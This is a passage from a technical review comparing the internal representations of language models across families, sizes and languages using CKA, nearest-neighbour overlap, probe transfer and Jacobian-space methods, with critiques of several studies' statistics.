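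The six models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. Each processed the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text. The author recorded residual-stream activations at nine evenly spaced depths, so each pair of models has 81 layer pairs. The table gives the highest and the mean debiased CKA over those layer pairs.

| Pair | Widths | Highest | Mean |
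|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 2,304 and 1,536 | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 3,072 and 2,560 | 0.181 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 3,072 and 2,304 | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 2,048 and 3,072 | 0.914 | 0.605 |

The Llama pair's highest score was four to five times the other pairs', and its mean was five to twelve times theirs. Cross-family scores peaked in late layers and fell sharply in the last few, where the author suggests that each model prepares predictions over its own vocabulary. The Llama models matched best at the earliest layer and almost as well at the final one, with a score of 0.886. The two pairs that include Pythia had the lowest means, perhaps because Pythia had much less training.

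The author shuffled the texts 500 times and recomputed the maximum and mean debiased CKA, leaving out the earliest layer. No shuffled score reached the real one, which gives p < 0.002. With 10,000 texts, debiased CKA varies by only about 0.00014 between shuffles, so even a mean of 0.05 is hundreds of standard deviations above chance. The test rules out little besides chance, since activations from two different sentences of the same document would also pass because they share a topic.

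Huh and colleagues based their case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on nearest-neighbour overlap. The four-family experiment didn't measure this overlap or include any model above three billion parameters, so it is a weak test of the hypothesis. The author was disappointed by these scores after mistakenly believing that the case was based on CKA scores of 0.4 to 0.8 that rose with model size.

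### Moving probes between models

Two models with a CKA of 0.2 could still have something useful in common, so the author tested whether probes transfer between models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is about sport, from a model's activations. The author trained a probe on one model, fitted a linear map between the two models' activations on the 10,000 general texts, and checked whether the probe still worked on mapped activations. The test used three yes-or-no tasks, on which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

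For Gemma and Qwen, the map connected the two layers with the highest CKA, layer 18 of Gemma and layer 23 of Qwen. Transferred probes reached 71.3 per cent on news topics and 63.6 per cent on toxicity, but stayed near 50 per cent on sentiment.

The topic probe reached 97 per cent accuracy when transferred between the Llama models, compared with 98.6 per cent for a probe trained directly on the larger model. This took a map of rank 128, which passes information through 128 directions. Maps of rank 32 or less hardly beat guessing. A simpler explanation than the author's "phase transition" is that low-rank maps reproduce the directions of greatest variance first, and those may not carry information about the topic. Sentiment transferred less well. The author reports its accuracy as both 66.7 and about 75 per cent, while a direct probe reached 86.2 per cent. The author's summary that transfer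 within the family averaged more than 90 per cent of direct accuracy is therefore generous, particularly since guessing alone would achieve more than half of direct accuracy.

Between Gemma and Qwen, maps fitted on a task's own texts did worse than the general maps, even though they should have had an advantage. They scored 50.2 per cent on topic and 58.9 per cent on toxicity. Overfitting is a possible cause, because a full map between these two layers has about 3.5 million weights.

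The author also trained probes to predict the next token. Between the Llama models, a transferred probe was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for a direct probe on the larger model. Gemma and Qwen have different vocabularies, and the author kept only the 500 most frequent of the 83,499 token strings they share. Between these two models, the transferred probe was right 4.9 per cent of the time. The author argues that it could not have done much better, because the models agreed on the next token only 10.3 per cent of the time. Probes transferred between Gemma and Qwen did better on the coarser task of predicting the next token's part of speech, with 25 to 30 per cent accuracy, compared with 37.8 per cent for a direct probe. The author points out that a probe can get some of these right just by favouring common categories.

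### An agreement rate that is too low

The figure of 10.3 per cent doesn't fit the accuracy of the direct probes, which was 66.8 per cent for Gemma and 75.3 per cent for Qwen. If the author scored both probes against the same next token on the same examples, both must have been right on at least

$$0.668 + 0.753 - 1 = 0.421$$

of the examples, and two probes that are both right agree. If their errors were independent, both would be right about half the time. The two sets of labels or examples must therefore have differed in some way. What follows is an inference from the published numbers, not a documented error.

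The activations may have come from different points in the text. If the author cut every text off after 128 tokens and kept the last activation, Gemma's 128th token might end at character 560 and Qwen's at character 590. The two rows would come from the same document but from different sentences, with different next tokens. The Llama models share a tokenizer, so their rows would come from the same point in the text. This error could produce high scores within a family and low scores between families even if all six models were equally similar.

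Mismatched rows lower CKA quickly. If a share $q$ of the rows match and the rest are unrelated, debiased CKA falls to about

$$q^2\,r,$$

where $r$ is the score with every row matched, because the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ can only agree between models if both rows match. With half of the rows matched, a true similarity of 0.88 would appear as 0.22. Rows from different parts of the same document would do somewhat better than unrelated rows, since they share a topic and a style.

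Other errors would matter less for the CKA scores. The author may have numbered the 500 tokens differently for the two models, which would ruin the next-token transfer but leave CKA unchanged. Or each probe may have learned to predict its own model's choice of next token instead of the real one. The minimum of 42 per cent would not apply then, but two competent models given identical text should still choose the same token far more often than one time in ten.

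The other transfer results only partly support the idea that the positions were mismatched. A map fitted on different parts of the same documents would mostly capture what those parts have in common, which is consistent with topic transferring better than sentiment. But mismatched positions would not explain why maps fitted on the short task texts did even worse, so there may have been more than one problem. Comparing the character position at which each row in a pair ends would show whether the positions were mismatched.

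Extreme values could also have lowered the scores, particularly for Gemma 2 2B, where coordinate 334 is large at many ordinary words. The author describes CKA as comparing cosine similarities, but the standard formula uses inner products. If the code scaled every activation to unit length, outlier dimensions are the only extreme values that could have lowered the scores.

### Why the two Llama models match so well

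The score of 0.91 is a poor guide to how similar models from one family usually are, because the two small Llama models were trained to imitate the same larger models. According to Meta's model card, both were trained partly to reproduce the token scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Meta also used pruning, which removes parts of a larger model to make a small one. To recover the lost performance, it then used distillation, which trains the small model on a larger model's outputs.

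The two models thus had the same teachers. Meta probably also pruned both from the same larger model, in which case they started training with many of the same weights. The author attributes the high score at the earliest layer to the shared tokenizer and similar embeddings. But a shared tokenizer only guarantees that the two models receive the same tokens, whereas shared starting weights could lead them to arrange the embeddings in the same way.

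### Larger comparisons

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's last-token activations on 1,000 texts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each pair of models, they averaged ordinary linear CKA over all layer pairs, which gave 276 scores, including one for each model paired with itself. The highest score was 0.92, for Phi-4 paired with itself. It is below 1 because a model's early layers differ from its late ones.

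The lowest of the 276 scores is 0.106, and three of the four cross-family means in the four-family experiment are lower. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because ordinary CKA has an upward bias that debiased CKA lacks and most of these models are larger. Still, one would expect this difference if mismatched rows had lowered the four-family scores.

Models from the same family tended to score higher in this comparison, but Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B had the lowest score of any pair. Gemma models also generally scored low with other families. The Gemma pair was still the lowest, at 0.288, when Potter and colleagues matched each layer with its most similar layer in the other model, so averaging over mismatched depths doesn't fully explain the low score. Extreme activation values at different inputs are a plausible cause.

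Pairs with higher similarity scores cooperated better in four games and produced less novel writing in four creative tasks. In a word-guessing game, a fitted statistical model predicted about 66 per cent more correct guesses for the most similar pairs than for the least similar. The relationship held after controls for model size and differences in performance. It does not show that similar activations cause cooperation, since models trained on similar data would probably also choose similar hints and guesses.

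In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) asked which grammatical and lexical features organise each model's activations. They tested 43 models from 10 families on 7,700 artificial sentences and used the activation at the final full stop. Each sentence has 12 known features, such as the type of relative clause it contains or the frequency of its words. For every layer, they fitted a formula that calculates the distance between two sentences from the differences in their features. They fitted it to match, as closely as possible, how the activations rank sentence pairs by distance. A feature's importance is how much the correlation between the two rankings falls when that feature's values are shuffled. The 12 importances form the layer's linguistic signature.

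Jalouzot and colleagues compared models in pairs by aligning the two sequences of signatures, stretching one to match the other where similar signatures appeared at different depths. They then tested which model properties predicted the resulting distances. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, amount of training data and number of layers mattered less, and architecture class hardly mattered.

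Release date is a proxy for many changes in design and data that happened together. Models from one family tend to appear at about the same time, so with ten families the analysis can't separate the effects of date and family very well. The signatures also capture only part of the geometry. The fitted distances had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the real distances in middle layers, but only about 0.2 in the shallowest and deepest layers.

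Jalouzot and colleagues excluded a version of Pythia 2.8B trained on deduplicated text because its signatures didn't resemble those of neighbouring Pythia models. They suspect a corrupted checkpoint or failed training. Brown and colleagues found low scores for a Pythia model of the same size, which is consistent with this suspicion. The four-family experiment used Pythia 2.8B in one of its pairs, but a problem with that model can't explain all of the low Pythia scores, because Pythia 1.4B had almost the same mean score with Llama.

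Klabunde and colleagues made an early attempt to measure similarity across model families in 2023. On commonsense sentences, StableLM Alpha differed from all the other models. Falcon also stood out on these sentences, but only by two of the four main measures, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity. On programming tasks, OpenLlama and OPT were the outliers. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that activations do not seem to be universal, but warned that some of their measures have no clear upper bound, so uniform scores could mean that all the models were equally similar or equally dissimilar.

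| Comparison | Measure | Texts | Activation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families, 5 pairs | Debiased CKA, highest and mean over 81 layer pairs | 10,000 from the Pile | Residual stream at nine depths | 0.18–0.22 at best between families, 0.91 within Llama |
| Potter and colleagues, 23 models | Linear CKA, mean over all layer pairs | 1,000 from WikiText, plus three other sets | Last token | 0.106–0.92, Gemma generally low |
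| Jalouzot and colleagues, 43 models | Distance between linguistic signatures | 7,700 artificial sentences | Final full stop | Release date and family matter most |
| Klabunde and colleagues, 11 models | Procrustes, Jaccard and others | Commonsense sentences and programming tasks | Last token, last layer | Ranking depends on measure and texts |

### Tokenizer, data or architecture

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, an architecture and much of their training data, so a family effect does not show which of these matters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Goldfish models, small transformers that share only an architecture. Each has its own vocabulary and was trained on its own texts in one language. The main comparison covers nine languages and models with 125 million parameters. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English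 in the non-English training sets.

The models work in different languages, so each row of the comparison pairs one model's activations for a sentence with the other model's activations for its translation. Zhou and colleagues computed ordinary linear CKA at the last layer in three ways and averaged the results over 36 language pairs and four sets of translations.

| Activation used | Translations | Shuffled sentences |
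|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average weighted towards later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Individual words, paired by automatic alignment | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Models can therefore reach fairly high CKA without a shared vocabulary or shared training texts. CKA also depends heavily on the choice of activations. The same models score 0.36 word by word and 0.76 with weighted averages over sentences. Averaging smooths out details that differ between the languages, and errors in the automatic alignment may also lower the word scores.

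Zhou and colleagues argue that the difference between translated and shuffled sentences isolates meaning. This isn't quite right, because a sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths, punctuation and names. Length could be a particular problem with plain averages. If the first of $T$ tokens carries a massive activation $M$, the average contains $M/T$, which depends on the length of the sentence. Weighting each token by its position reduces that term to

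$$\frac{2M}{T(T+1)},$$

or from $M/30$ to $M/465$ for a sentence of 30 tokens. The weighted averages nevertheless had higher CKA than the plain ones, so first tokens probably don't explain the result.

Matching individual sentences gives stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 88.7 per cent of the test sentences, the nearest activation in the other model was the correct translation, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. Length and punctuation alone could hardly identify one sentence among a thousand. A more flexible linear map got closer to the target activations on average but found the correct translation for only 81.4 per cent of the sentences.

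Another experiment tested whether one model could use another's activations. It took a German prompt about a country's capital and replaced the activations at the country's name with the English model's rotated activations for a different country. This raised the probability the German model gave to the second country's capital in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50 per cent for random vectors. For four other target languages, the rotated activations had this effect in at least 66 per cent of cases.

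Zhou and colleagues say the replacement flips the prediction, but they counted any rise in the capital's probability as a success, which is an easier standard to meet than a flipped prediction. They also chose a starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, partly to maximise the rotation's success rate. The results are still well above those for random vectors, and more encouraging than the weak transfer between Gemma and Qwen. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* also reports successful transfer through learned maps.

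Zhou and colleagues also varied the architecture, comparing five models they class as monolingual, which have about a billion parameters and come from different research groups. CKA on translated sentences ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 over the ten pairs and averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.70 with Zh-Pythia, a Chinese model of the same design, but 0.84 with Tucano, a Portuguese model. Sharing a design evidently mattered less than other differences, such as English being further from Chinese than from Portuguese.

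Pythia 1.4B also appears in the four-family experiment, where its best debiased score with Llama 1B was 0.21, on identical English text. Its score with Tucano was 0.84, or about 0.80 after removing the chance component with the approximate formula from the retest. Sentence averages account for some of the difference, and perhaps much of it, given how far the Goldfish scores fell for single words. Still, it is surprising that Pythia resembles a Portuguese model so much more than an English-capable one, which is another reason to suspect that the rows in the four-family experiment did not match.

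The content of the training data seems to matter more than architecture. Among the Goldfish models, pairs of languages with similar grammar had higher CKA, and the rank correlation between grammatical distance and CKA was −0.64. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Similar languages are also easier to align word by word and sentence by sentence, so some of this effect may come from the test sentences. In Jalouzot and colleagues' comparison, a middle layer of Pythia 6.9B had a signature much closer to a Mamba layer's than to a Qwen3 layer's, even though Pythia and Qwen3 are transformers and Mamba isn't. Mamba and Pythia share a training dataset, the Pile, and a tokenizer, either of which could explain the match.

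The tokenizer's own contribution is harder to determine. Potter and colleagues found that similarity in early layers was most strongly associated with cooperation and novelty, and they suggest that the way models represent words may be responsible. A shared tokenizer should also matter most in early layers. But none of these experiments changed the tokenizer while keeping the data and architecture fixed, and models with the same tokenizer often come from the same developer and have similar training data.

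## Matching layers by depth across 24 language models

In the previous section, the four-family experiment reported the highest and mean scores over 81 layer pairs, while Potter and colleagues averaged over every pair of layers. Averaging lowers the score even for similar models, because it includes pairs of layers at very different stages of processing. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) kept the layer pairs separate for 24 models and found a regular pattern.

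The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. Each processed the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles. Wolfram and Schein recorded the last token's activation after every layer. For every pair of layers from two models, they computed mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the average fraction of a text's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine distance, that the two layers share. Unrelated layers would score about 0.005.

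### How to read an affinity matrix

The scores for two models form an affinity matrix, with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. In the invented example below, model A has four layers and model B has eight. Layers at the same relative depth share 60 per cent of their neighbours, and layers further apart in relative depth share fewer.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 | B8 |
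|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The high scores run from the top left to the bottom right, a pattern Wolfram and Schein call diagonal structure. Every layer of A has a counterpart in B with a score of 0.60, but the mean over all 32 pairs is 0.30. Comparing layers with the same number is no better, with a mean of 0.29 and a score of only 0.10 for layer 4, which is the last layer of A but a middle layer of B.

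An input's nearest neighbours change as each layer adds to the residual stream, so early and late layers of the same model have different neighbours. Low scores away from the diagonal therefore don't mean that the models differ. The whole matrix would have similar values if neighbours stayed the same throughout both models, and every cell would be near 0.005 if the models had nothing in common.

### The diagonal pattern and its significance

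Wolfram and Schein give the example of a web page about ice climbing. Seven of the page's ten nearest neighbours were the same in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Six were the same in layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 had none in common.

All 276 pairs of models had diagonal structure. The best-matching layers were at roughly proportional depths, and the best matches were about equally good at every depth. The pattern remained even with one neighbour instead of ten.

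Proportional depth is only an approximation. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 is 31 per cent of the way through Llama, while layer 20 is 48 per cent of the way through Gemma. The difference can be larger for models of very different sizes. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80, but their early layers matched almost one to one, and the long middle of the 70B model corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral. Wolfram and Schein suggest that any model needs a certain number of layers to parse its input, and that smaller models can do the more abstract work that follows in fewer layers. Matching by percentage alone would pair Mistral's layer 15 with layer 37 or 38 of the 70B model, probably well past its best counterpart.

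To test the pattern statistically, Wolfram and Schein compared the mean score near the diagonal with the mean score elsewhere. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the other has $m$, they count layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the other as near the diagonal when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m.$$

The mean score was higher near the diagonal for every pair of models. A simple t-test gave p-values of at most 0.0000008, but it treats the cells as independent, even though neighbouring cells have similar scores. Wolfram and Schein therefore also built 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix from randomly chosen 5 × 5 blocks, which preserves local similarity but destroys any large-scale pattern. The largest p-value from this test was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks. Since they claim that every pair has the pattern, the largest p-value is the relevant one and needs no correction for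 the number of tests.

This test is less strict when the models' depths differ, because the region near the diagonal is then wide. It covers 26 per cent of the matrix for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but 81 per cent for models with 16 and 80 layers. The remaining cells all pair earlier layers of one model with later layers of the other. Passing the test then shows that early and late layers differ in a similar way in both models, which would also be true if each model had three broad blocks of layers, like the ones Brown and colleagues found in Pythia. The positions of the best-matching layers are better evidence for a finer correspondence than the p-values.

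The match between layers at similar depths doesn't depend on attention. One of the 24 models, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) also compares transformers with state-space models, token by token. All the models in that comparison share a tokenizer, so the rows of their activation matrices correspond exactly. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the overlap was high at corresponding depths.

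### Other kinds of text and instruction tuning

Film reviews produced much the same pattern as news articles, but random strings of 100 characters did not. With random strings, the early and late layers of different models resembled one another regardless of depth, because they mostly grouped strings that ended in the same few characters, such as "Uc". The middle layers of different models had little in common. Two models can therefore have high similarity scores without going through a similar sequence of stages, and a single score per pair of models would not reveal this.

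Wolfram and Schein also gave English book passages to one model and their German translations to the other. Scores were lower than when both models received text in the same language, and the diagonal structure was weak. Middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late layers.

The researchers also compared the original Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow requests. The two versions matched closely at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. The choice of texts can therefore determine whether a comparison detects a change in training.

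### Language families in Jacobian space

Two models could group texts in the same way but use the resulting activations differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares how activations affect a model's output. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word a direction at a given layer. On average over many texts, a small push along that direction raises the model's score for the word more than an equally small push in any other direction.

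Let $h_{\ell,p}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, let $L$ be the last layer, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding row for word $t$, adjusted for the final normalisation. Then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations at the same and later positions. The vectors $v_t$ for all words make up the model's Jacobian space, or J-space. Each row of the comparison represents a word instead of a text. Two J-spaces are similar if the same words have similar directions in both.

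Murphy and Brostow studied 23 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They chose 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five families, subtracted the mean vector, and applied debiased CKA to the cosines between words. They matched layers by relative depth. The average CKA score over 207 pairs of models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87 per cent of the depth. The table gives other scores for comparison.

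| What they compared between families | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| J-space, late layers | 0.78 |
| Activations, late layers | 0.76 |
| Activations with extreme values clipped, late layers | 0.88 |
| Unembedding rows alone | 0.64 |
| J-space, late layers, after randomising all layers' weights (ten models) | 0.57 |
| J-space with shuffled words | 0.002 |

Much of the agreement is present in the unembedding matrices. The score is 0.57 with random layers, because the residual stream carries the trained unembedding directions through unchanged. Trained layers add about 0.2. When Murphy and Brostow removed the part of each J-space that the unembedding could predict, late layers still scored 0.54, so the layers contribute some agreement of their own.

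The activation scores are surprisingly high given the four-family experiment, which found debiased CKA of about 0.2 between families. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Murphy and Brostow averaged each word's activation over many snippets of text ending in that word. Averaging removes the effects of particular contexts, where models may differ more. Still, models from different families do not always have low debiased CKA. Clipping raised the activation score by 0.12, further evidence that a few extreme values can hide similarity.

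Murphy and Brostow also measured the overlap between each word's ten nearest neighbours, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. This score rose with depth too.

### What "up to a rotation" means

Murphy and Brostow conclude that J-spaces agree approximately up to a rotation. If the inner products between all pairs of word vectors were the same in two models, apart from an overall scale, a single rotation or reflection would map every word's vector in one model onto the same word's vector in the other, apart from that scale. When the models have different widths, the rotation applies to the subspace they can share.

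Late layers matched only partially after the best rotation, with a Procrustes similarity of 0.77, where 1 is an exact match. This corresponds to 0.68 on the Procrustes distance scale used earlier, which runs from 0 to 1.41. Shuffled words gave a similarity of 0.40, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can partly fit unrelated vectors. A rotation fitted on some words also worked for others. In an experiment that pushed one model's activations along directions taken from another, the rotation recovered 92 per cent of what the best linear map achieved.

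Murphy and Brostow's analysis also bears on the dispute about whether a similarity score should ignore stretching. The argument for ignoring it left out normalisation, but Murphy and Brostow prove that when a model divides each activation by its length before using it, its weights can undo only rotations and uniform scaling. A stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and no linear map can correct for this after the division. The relative spread of activations along different directions is therefore a real property of most current models, which favours scores such as CKA over CCA. The proof concerns one model at a time, so it does not explain why two models' activations should differ by little more than a rotation.

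### Does alignment between families grow with size?

To answer this question, which the retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis left open, Murphy and Brostow fitted the similarity $A_{ij}$ of models $i$ and $j$ from different families with

$$A_{ij} = a_{F(i)F(j)} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac12\big(\log_{10}N_i+\log_{10}N_j\big)+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$N_i$ is the number of parameters of model $i$, $F(i)$ is its family, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error. Each pair of families has its own constant $a$, so two unusually similar families can't create a false size effect. The slope $\gamma$ is the expected increase in similarity when both models are ten times larger, and the expected increase is half as much when only one is.

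| Measure, late layers of J-space | Slope $\gamma$ | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | 0.052 | 0.022 to 0.087 |
| Normalised neighbour overlap | 0.068 | 0.042 to 0.101 |

Alignment between families grows slowly with model size. Most of the growth in CKA occurred below about a billion parameters, a range that only the Pythia and Qwen3 families cover, and it levelled off in larger models. Gemma-3 models had lower CKA than the rest at every size, between 0.66 and 0.71. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the plateau, because lenses computed from separate halves of the texts agreed almost perfectly.

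Neighbour overlap probably continues to grow a little beyond a billion parameters. When Murphy and Brostow fitted each family separately, larger models shared more neighbours with other families in all five, including the three whose smallest model has a billion parameters. Overlap rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 for each tenfold increase in one model's size, and each family has few models. The evidence for growth is weaker for activations, where the interval for the neighbour slope ran from 0.006 to 0.113.

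Murphy and Brostow used debiased CKA and fixed the relative depth in advance, so the main objections to the earlier CKA trends do not apply to these results. But the results do not suggest that overall geometry keeps converging indefinitely as models grow, because a tenfold increase in size above a billion parameters made little difference to CKA.

### A theory based on hierarchical languages

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why separately trained models go through similar stages. It proposes an explanation for a related observation, that a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations in a model's middle layers. The paper assumes that language has a hidden hierarchy whose abstract upper levels are the same in every language, while the lower levels, such as vocabulary, differ.

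Doshi and colleagues test this idea on artificial languages. Each sentence comes from a tree with $L=4$ levels. The top symbol produces two symbols at the next level, each of those produces two more, and so on until there are 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in four ways. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own symbols and rules for the lowest one, two or three levels. To produce a sentence and its translation, they generate the shared upper part of the tree once and complete it separately with each language's own rules.

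The best possible next-token predictor for these languages is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. From the tokens read so far, it first computes how likely each symbol is at the lowest hidden level, then uses the result to do the same one level higher. If a node has children 1 and 2, the belief that the node is symbol $b$ is proportional to

$$u(b) = \sum_{(a_1,a_2)} \psi(b,a_1,a_2)\,u_1(a_1)\,u_2(a_2),$$

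where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the beliefs about the children and $\psi$ is 1 if $b$ can produce the pair $(a_1,a_2)$ and 0 otherwise. After reaching the top, the algorithm works back down to the position of the next token and ends with a probability for each possible token.

Doshi and colleagues assign each step to one layer of an idealised network. For a language with $L$ levels, the upward pass takes $L-1$ steps and the downward pass takes $L$, so a four-level language needs seven layers. During the upward pass, each layer's activation contains the new beliefs and all the earlier ones, because the downward pass uses them. Afterwards, the used beliefs shrink by half at each layer.

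Under this mapping, translations should have little in common in the early layers, which contain only beliefs about language-specific symbols. Similarity should peak in the middle layers, which add beliefs about the shared upper levels, then fall as the downward pass returns to the vocabulary of one language. It should be higher when languages share more levels, but never perfect, because the middle layers still carry language-specific beliefs.

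Doshi and colleagues measured similarity with neighbour overlap and with information imbalance. To compute information imbalance, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set of activations, then its rank among that sentence's neighbours in the other set. The result is near 0 if the nearest neighbours agree and about 1 if the two sets are unrelated. Eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial languages followed the predicted curve closely, as did pairs of transformers each trained on only one of the languages. In transformers with more layers, the same curve was spread over the greater depth.

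The comparison with pretrained models is encouraging but more limited. OLMo-3-7B had the predicted curve for English and Polish sentences, but the middle-layer peak was already known, so the theory explains it after the fact. A better test is the new prediction that translations should become more similar after subtracting from each layer's activations the part that a linear map can predict from the previous layer, because this removes the older, language-specific beliefs. This prediction held at most layers of OLMo-3-7B and Mistral 7B for English paired with Polish and with Romanian.

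All of these comparisons in pretrained models are between two languages inside one model. The evidence that the theory applies to separately trained models comes from the small transformers. Doshi and colleagues chose the fading rate that best fitted trained transformers, and they mixed the two languages within some training sentences. Without mixing, transformers tended to learn a shortcut that moved the peak close to the last layer. In a variant where the shape of the tree differs from sentence to sentence, as it does in natural language, the peak was again in the middle.

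The theory accounts for part of what Wolfram and Schein found. Two models that read the same text share its surface as well as its abstract content, so their similarity need not fall in the first or last layers, and on English text it hardly did. On translated text, the middle layers were more similar than those at either end. Stretching the same steps over more layers would also produce a diagonal, but it would not explain why the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B match almost one to one, unless the larger model adds steps mainly in the middle.

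### Surface overlap or meaning

Two models might have the same neighbours for a text only because both group texts that contain the same words. In the ice-climbing example, many of the shared neighbours at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Using the last token makes this more likely, because in the first few layers its activation depends mostly on the token itself and the words just before it. The token-by-token comparison has a similar problem, since every occurrence of "dog" starts from the same embedding in a given model.

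Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words influence activations at every depth, even in models trained to represent meaning. They also found a region at middle depth where both wording and meaning were poorly represented. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more for inputs that shared a word form than for inputs that shared a meaning.

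*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) shows how this could affect similarity scores. It correlates the distances between 160 prose passages across five models. The rank correlation was at least 0.90 at the embedding layer, which the paper attributes to words the passages share. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer. Differences in passage length and word rarity explained little of this, but neither measures how many words two passages share. Wolfram and Schein found steady scores rather than a dip, perhaps because their measure uses only neighbours and this correlation uses all distances.

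Wolfram and Schein argue that surface features don't explain the main result. If mentions of Twitter determined the neighbours at layer 10, something else must have determined them at layer 30, and both models changed at corresponding depths. This is a good argument for a shared sequence of stages, but models could also share a sequence of surface features. Middle layers did not agree on the random strings, so matching final characters can't explain why middle layers agree on web text, though shared words still could.

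Translations are more informative because most of the words differ. The weak diagonal between English and German suggests that some of the agreement comes from meaning, although names, numbers and punctuation often stay the same in translation. The Goldfish models from the previous section are stronger evidence, since a rotation between models trained on different languages usually identified the correct translation. J-space comparisons also avoid overlap between texts because they use individual words. Their late-layer CKA was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed what they could predict from word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors. Some of the remaining similarity might come from spelling or part of speech rather than meaning.

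Surface overlap therefore probably explains much of the agreement in the earliest layers and an unknown share in later layers, but not all of it. A direct test would repeat the 24-model comparison after excluding any neighbour that shares its last few words, or several uncommon words, with the original text. If the diagonal remained about as strong, shared wording could not be its main cause.

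## Sixteen models on 800 reasoning problems

Two models can process the same text in similar stages and still give different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether similar activations go with successful reasoning by giving 800 problems to 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families. They used 200 problems each from GSM8K (multi-step mathematics problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completions).

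Usama and Chang recorded each model's activation at the last token of each problem, at every layer, and compared models with ordinary linear CKA. The main scores are averages over all 91 pairs of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many of these 14 models solved it.

| Comparison | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems, solved by 0 to 4 models | 0.897 |
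| Easy problems, solved by 10 to 14 models | 0.830 |
| Layers before a probe can predict correctness | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models share a way of encoding their input but not of reasoning about it. They also argue that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, since untrained models scored higher than trained ones. These are large claims to base on CKA without debiasing, particularly with only about 200 problems in each difficulty group.

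### Chance values in the difficulty groups

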